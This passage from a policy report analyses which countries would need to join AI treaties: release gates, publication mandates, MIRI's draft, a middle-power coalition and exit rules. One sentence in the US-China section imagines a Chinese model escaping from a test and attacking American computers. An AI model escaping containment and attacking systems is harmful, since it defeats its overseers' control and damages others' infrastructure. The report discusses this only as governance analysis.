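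cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports an objection to the leaders' call from Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin. He argued that a worldwide agreement takes years, while the EU and the US government could already bind the leading developers by enforcing European law and the laws against hacking. The EU has power over developers because of its large market, while the US has power because the companies are based there. The objection is strongest against the EU, which signed the call although it could already enforce its own law. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. For Kenya or Moldova, which have neither a large market nor a frontier developer, a joint appeal may be the most they can do.

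### Can companies fill the gap?

President Macron tried a different approach on 9 November 2026, when France brought governments and developers together to endorse a joint declaration (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). According to Global News, the first endorsers included the governments of Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. The French developer Mistral also signed. The American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Sierra Leone attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

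The developers promised to report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and to build ways of shutting them down. The shutdown promise resembles the "kill switch" duty that American states left out of their later bills. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, in one public collection. Governments promised to protect whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

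The Paris Call declaration covers much of what a publication mandate would require, but it is voluntary. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

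The declaration still shows that governments can get commitments from developers without hosting them. Companies based in the United States made promises to a French president, though no American law required them to. They may have signed because the promises were easy to keep and they were already doing much of what they promised. They can also withdraw without their government's involvement, so this kind of coverage could disappear the first time a commitment delays an important release.

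### The organisation China founded

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with its headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 states signed its founding treaty a year later. In the proposal, China emphasised shared innovation, help for countries falling behind in AI, and closer coordination of national rules, none of which would stop a developer from releasing an untested model.

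The organisation is still a useful comparison with the September call. China's GDP alone gives it a slightly larger share of the world economy than the call's 20 signatories have together. China's developers are also close to the frontier and publish many of their best models. If the organisation's members ever agreed on a release gate, it would bind companies that the September signatories can barely influence. But the decision would depend almost entirely on China, however many other countries were members.

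Counting members can mislead even more. In July 2026, all 193 UN member states took part in an AI dialogue in Geneva, along with companies and researchers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum of its kind. Those states cover nearly everything in the table except Taiwan's chip factories, but the dialogue was only for discussion, and its second session is not until May 2027.

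### The United States and China

The United States and China could do the most through an agreement, but they have so far agreed on very little. Their economic officials met on 20 September 2026, four days before a planned meeting between President Trump and President Xi. The Jakarta Post reports that the officials discussed creating a channel to communicate about AI concerns, and The Straits Times reports that they promised further talks on AI safety.

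A communication channel could help in an emergency. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and attacked American computers, for instance, Chinese officials could tell American officials that it was an accident. But a channel doesn't limit what any developer may release, and neither country has to pass a law to use it. The day before the officials met, Trump promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

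Some progress is possible before these two agree, and positions can change quickly, as they did when the superpowers suddenly agreed on biological weapons in 1971. But a coalition without these two can't substitute for them on a release gate, however much GDP it has.

### Can developers or data centres move?

A threshold based on which countries host the developers would be of little use if companies could easily move to another country. They could try to move their legal headquarters, their staff or their computers, but each is difficult for different reasons.

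Changing the legal headquarters is mostly paperwork, but it would achieve little on its own. A company with thousands of employees in San Francisco has to obey American law wherever it is incorporated. Moving the staff is much harder, since many would refuse to go and competitors nearby would be glad to hire them. The American government might also stop the company from taking its models along. The government's June 2026 order treated foreigners' use of Mythos and Fable as an export that needed a licence, and sending the weights of such a model abroad is much more clearly an export.

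Data centres are the easiest part to move, at least before they are built. In 2025, OpenAI announced plans for large sites in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, both of which later signed the September call. A government with such a site could require inspections or, in an extreme case, cut off the power. But the chips are American designs, and the United States requires a licence to export advanced ones to the Emirates. The developer is also American and can move its work to other sites.

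If this trend continues, the American share of computing power will fall while the American share of developers stays the same. A treaty that measured computing power by location would then overstate the influence of the Emirates and Norway. Measuring it by the owner's home country would avoid this, but would miss a Chinese developer that rented American-owned chips in Malaysia. A well-designed treaty would probably have to record both.

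### Could middle powers create a new host?

Middle powers could also build their own frontier developer, so that they no longer depend on other host countries. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues that they could do this together. It estimates that existing, planned and achievable computing capacity in Europe and its partners would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China.

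The figure of 87 is less promising than it sounds, because it includes people who grew up in Europe, India or Canada, now work for American companies, and would have to want to come home. The blueprint also concedes that keeping up with the frontier would probably take far more investment. A coalition that in 2029 matched the best models of 2026 would have an impressive research programme but would not host a frontier developer.

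Recent commitments are small by comparison. On 3 December 2026, eight European companies promised to cooperate on AI, including a plan for Mistral and ASML to develop computing capacity. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) also reports that 80 companies presented about 30 other projects worth a little over €3 billion. Anthropic alone had computing commitments of more than $417 billion, over a hundred times as much. Canada is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere. Britain and Norway agreed in November to work together on computing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These plans could help the countries run AI models securely, but they are nowhere near enough to train one that competes with the best.

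But the political motive is getting stronger. At the December event, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen justified the investment by saying that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies. The more a host country uses its control over developers against its allies, the more reason those allies have to create developers outside its control. That could take many years or never happen, but a treaty should have some way to add new hosts.

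A new host country would add another government that could undermine a release gate. If a jointly owned developer were a French company with a Norwegian data centre and some funding from Canada, the three governments would have to agree in advance whose law decided whether it could release a model.

### What open weights do to hosting

A government can control the developers it hosts, but not the models they have already published. Its control over private models is also temporary, because open models catch up. If the best Chinese models are about eight months behind and their developers keep publishing them, a dangerous ability that first appears in a private American model could be in an open one about eight months later. An American release gate would delay public access to that ability by those eight months. That might be long enough to fix the software that a hacking model could attack,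 but it is much too short for most treaties.

This strengthens the case for counting host countries, including China, in a release gate. The largest open models need many advanced chips to serve large numbers of users, so even after release a government could require data centres to refuse to run a model known to be dangerous. That control would not work on smaller models, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer chips.

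Open weights mostly make the choice between GDP and developer location less important for a publication mandate, because companies that already publish full models supply something better than an analog, though no law requires them to.

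## What participation have proposed AI treaties asked for?

Proposals for AI agreements differ on who has to join first. Some start with the United States and China, which host the leading developers. Others start with a large group of middle powers, or with national rules that governments link later. Most of these proposals limit how companies train AI models, not how they release them, so only some of their thresholds suit a release mandate.

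| Plan | First members | When it takes effect | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China halt (2025) | The United States and China | Not stated | No AI chips, then sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| Middle-power coalition (2025) | Any states, probably without the superpowers | At 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Trade limits that can grow into full economic isolation |
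| International agency and chip agreement (2024) | Mostly the United States and its allies | In stages | No advanced chips |
| Jurisdictional certification (2023) | Any state that meets the standards | One state at a time | Restrictions on trade in AI products |

### The United States and China first

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group focused on the danger of human extinction from AI. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think that could take decades.

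The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

None of the draft's fifteen articles sets the number of states that must ratify it before it enters into force, even though members must register their chip clusters within 120 days of that date. In practice it needs two, the United States and China, because they are at first the only members of the Executive Council, which makes the main decisions by consensus. Either can veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Other members can recommend amendments, but only the council can adopt them.

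*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has much the same rules but shares power more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and it decides by majority. The other members could therefore outvote the United States and China even if the two voted together. That might attract smaller countries, but it would make it harder to persuade the two governments the treaty needs most. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly.

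Both drafts deal with Taiwan's unusual status by copying an arrangement from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Why MIRI doesn't require every country to join

Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to every country. If the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years. But a halt can apply in a country that has not joined, if members can prevent that country from training advanced models. MIRI argues that they could, mainly by controlling chips:

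- Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to outsiders.
- The chips that outsiders already own would wear out and become obsolete.
- Outsiders could not secretly use members' chips over the internet, because inspectors would monitor how those chips were used.
- Members would forbid their own citizens and companies to help with banned research anywhere.

Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power, and poorer ones would get help with costs. Countries that stayed out could face bans on their AI services, sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage or destroy its AI hardware.

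The argument depends heavily on China joining, since China is the most likely to build its own supply of advanced chips. It also depends on dangerous training continuing to need many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, too few for the draft to monitor. They would therefore also ban some AI research, although they call research bans controversial and normally a bad idea. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to overcome its disadvantage through better algorithms alone.

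MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that governments adopt all this in stages. The two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each begins tracking its own chips. They then open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs. They negotiate limits and invite other countries to join only after that. The channel that American and Chinese officials discussed in September 2026 would fit into this path, well before any limit on developers.

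*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Companies could train models above a computing threshold, but only under strict oversight. Government AI safety institutes would audit the models and the companies' security and management, and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

This design also needs the host countries to take part. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Other governments would then have to trust its results. The United States has such an institute. China had no official one when they wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. Countries with no institute could share a regional one, so their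 lack of one would be much easier to fix.

### A coalition without the superpowers

A 2025 proposal is aimed at middle powers, which can neither win the race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. Such a country could ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, a strategy the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". The proposal instead recommends that middle powers combine to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence.

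Their agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. They think a group that large could put real pressure on a superpower, and that it could form without a superpower joining. Until then, signing has few drawbacks. Governments can show one another that they are willing to act without angering Washington or Beijing while the group is still weak.

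Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also list forbidden kinds of AI research and a penalty for each. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. All members would impose each penalty together, so that a superpower could not easily single out one of them for retaliation.

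Under the coalition plan, membership would grow because each new member makes joining more attractive and staying out more harmful. Eventually, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the one left outside would be isolated. Everyone would then accept inspections and limits like those in MIRI's draft. Both plans therefore aim for a similar agreement, but MIRI's needs the superpowers at the start, while the coalition plan is designed to pressure them into joining later.

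### Which countries could reach 20 percent?

The population requirement is much harder for rich countries to meet than the GDP requirement. The table uses the IMF's nominal GDP figures and the UN's population estimates for 2025, when the world had about 8.23 billion people.

| Coalition | World GDP | World population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 without the United States | 18% | 5% | No |
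| EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |

The EU and India could bring the agreement into force by themselves:

- **GDP:** $21.1 trillion + $4.1 trillion = $25.2 trillion, and 25.2 ÷ 117.2 = 22%.
- **Population:** 450 million + 1,464 million = 1,914 million, and 1,914 ÷ 8,232 = 23%.

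Without India, China or the United States, the six rich members in the table would need to add countries with about 880 million people. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, the next four most populous countries, would be enough, but all four governments would have to agree to confront both superpowers. The countries behind the September 2026 call would fall far short on population, even with the whole EU.

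India is therefore close to essential, although no country has a formal veto. *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (2026), from the think tank CEPS, discusses such coalitions in general and lists India as a special case, calling it a swing state in the BRICS group of emerging economies and saying that its democracy has weakened considerably. India is also missing from the September call, which asked for far less than an embargo.

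The population requirement would make the coalition look less like a club of rich countries, but it adds little economic pressure. Nigeria, for example, has about 3 percent of the world's people but 0.2 percent of its nominal GDP. A requirement about chip supplies, such as ASML's machines, would probably add more pressure.

A threshold of 20 percent may also be too low for the harsher penalties. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, where outsiders retaliate, a country benefits from joining only when more than half of the others already have. The EU and India together have a smaller economy than the United States. If they began a trade war with 22 percent of world GDP, other governments might stay out of it. The coalition could reduce this risk by starting with export controls at 20 percent and setting a higher threshold for embargoes.

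### Would such a coalition hold together?

The United States could pressure the agreement's members one at a time. It might offer Canada lower tariffs for leaving, or threaten to reduce military support for a European ally. The rule that members act together would spread the harm if a superpower retaliated against the whole group, but it wouldn't prevent a private offer to one government. The EU's retreat over foreign flights shows how quickly a threat to one large company can weaken a common position.

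One of the proposal's authors accepted this criticism and said the first version had not dealt with it. The author suggested that very heavy penalties for leaving might help, but that the main protection would be leaders who truly believed in the danger. A leader who expected superintelligence to end their country's independence, even in the best case, would be hard to buy off. Heavy penalties for leaving could, however, discourage governments from joining, especially if their successors might not share that belief.

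Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, makes a similar objection to a middle-power plan that threatens to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. Leicht agrees that a plan to affect AI development needs to be about that ambitious, but says this one is an all-in strategy that members could not back out of, and that any member would gain a lot by defecting. Leicht also thinks the plan could not win support because middle powers have very different politics.

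The penalties may also fail if American or Chinese leaders think superintelligence is two to five years away and would give them a decisive advantage. They might then accept huge economic losses to get it, and the proposal concedes that even complete isolation might not stop them at that point.

The author replied that this is why the proposal includes a right of self-defence. Economic penalties could slow the superpowers' AI programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence, which the author thought had a good chance of working. That is a lot to ask of countries that may have no nuclear weapons and may depend on a superpower for their defence. It also means that 20 percent of world GDP is enough only if the coalition forms early, because military strength could later matter more than either of the plan's percentages.

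### National rules that governments link together later

Belfield's plan comes closest to starting with one country's law. National regulators would first make developers report large training runs, assess their risks beforehand and improve security. They would introduce a release gate later. An International AI Agency would make these national systems consistent and monitor them. It would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, whose members were mostly the United States and its allies.

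To support the agency, a Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulations. Belfield would also use access to chips as an incentive within each country, where a company that refused oversight could not get enough of them to train a frontier model.

The plan could start with a small number of countries if they included the ones that control the chip supply. This should be manageable, because many steps in that supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the United States would have to keep chips from countries without good safety rules, and since late 2025 it has been moving towards selling more chips to China for commercial and diplomatic reasons.

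Belfield expected progress to be gradual and thought the new institutions might take years or decades to build. Governments can start now under this approach, but they can also stop. For example, Belfield hoped to build partly on President Biden's order requiring developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The 2023 proposal for jurisdictional certification, by Robert Trager and co-authors, would also use trade restrictions. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an International AI Organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, if they met international standards. To be certified, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The organisation could be part of the UN or independent, and governments might not need a treaty to create it.

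The organisation could also judge whether two countries' conditional laws match, and it would be harder to accuse the organisation of looking for excuses than to accuse a rival government.

Countries would not all join the plan at once, so the first few members could be in a difficult position. If only Norway and Canada were certified, they would have to restrict trade with American developers, who would hardly notice the loss. If the EU and the United States were certified, most developers elsewhere would want their countries to qualify. Governments could start certifying immediately but delay the trade restrictions until members made up a large enough market.

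Leicht warns that laws using access to consumers to change what happens abroad work best the first time, when legislators can introduce them quietly as technical rules. The EU has already used this method several times, and the US government now watches for it. A certification plan that openly threatened to restrict trade would get much more attention.

### The case against AI safety treaties

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) oppose binding agreements of any size. They think the United States leads in AI and would give up that lead for promises that rivals won't keep. In their view, authoritarian states would never be bound by such a treaty but could use the negotiations to weaken democratic norms. More members would not help if the most important ones cheated.

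They also doubt that governments could agree on what to require. Even people in the same country disagree about what makes an AI "safe" or "aligned", and a rule limiting what AI systems could say might conflict with the US Constitution's free-speech protections. Inspectors would need deep access to models and data, which companies and governments would be unlikely to grant.

A draft by Scher and colleagues from later in 2025 avoids the disagreement over values by regulating quantities of chips and arithmetic operations, which two governments can count even if they disagree completely about what an AI should say. To catch cheating, the draft combines chip inspections with national intelligence and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, if both council members agreed.

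That last condition is a serious weakness, because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, but those may not reveal what a model in a military data centre is doing. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good reason to take this part of the criticism seriously.

A country has more reason to fear losing its lead if it acts alone than if it acts with its closest rival. If the United States and China stopped at the same time and each could check on the other, neither would catch up by cheating openly. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative has at least a 10 percent risk of human extinction. McBride and Thierer put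 the word "existential" in quotation marks, so much of the disagreement is about the size of the danger.

McBride and Thierer also report that many AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers. Any plan that relies on market access could run into the same problem.

### How easily should countries be able to leave?

Finke assumes that an agreement to limit AI training includes China and all the NATO countries. These 33 states have about two-thirds of world GDP, by the IMF's nominal figures. Some states outside the agreement still have a little ability to develop frontier AI. Finke thinks members would probably press them to join, but plans for the case where they don't.

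Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider buys enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. MIRI's draft requires twelve months. If a member gave notice when an outsider started building, and the outsider finished in four months, the member would still be bound for another eight.

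The two periods differ because the plans rest on different assumptions about outsiders. MIRI expects members to keep chips from outsiders, so the main danger is a member that leaves and starts racing to develop AI. Its draft requires a departing member to first give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Finke assumes that members can't reliably stop outsiders from getting chips, or even predict when they will. An easier exit also protects national sovereignty, which makes governments more willing to join and less likely to cheat.

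Outsiders could give members a legal reason to leave a treaty even if it has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after some fundamental changes that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks a likely example is an outsider gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the members.

Governments would also want to know when the limits would end. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out what would make it safe to relax the limits. This might attract countries that would never sign a permanent ban, but companies could spend the period preparing to race as soon as it ended.

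### Do these thresholds suit release mandates?

A **publication mandate** needs none of the thresholds in these plans, because one host country can make its own developers publish. The plans need thresholds because they have to stop every dangerous project in the world. A mandate could also conflict with MIRI's draft, which forbids members from sharing research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI, because the training scripts that Upadhyay and colleagues want developers to publish might sometimes contain such research.

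MIRI's choice of members suits a release gate better than its penalties do. A gate needs both the United States and China, but few governments would accept sabotage or air strikes as a response to a missing safety test. Refusing to sell chips would be more proportionate.

The 20 percent thresholds suit a release gate poorly, because a coalition can meet both without hosting any leading developer. It would then have to rely on its customers. Suppose the illustrative developer again earns 35 percent of its revenue outside the United States and almost none in China. The EU and India, with 22 of the 57 percentage points of world GDP outside those two countries, would account for about

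(22 ÷ 57) × 35% = 14%

of its revenue, or $2.7 billion in yearly profit. They could impose a cheap gate on it but not one that cost $5 billion a year. India's population would help them meet the threshold without adding much to that sum.

Finke's reasoning about exit also applies to release gates, but the notice period could be much shorter because a company can publish a model's weights in minutes, whereas a data centre takes months to build. A government can suspend a release gate without dismantling anything, and restore it later. A treaty could therefore let members suspend their gates as soon as an outsider released a comparable model, which would make joining less risky for the first few countries.
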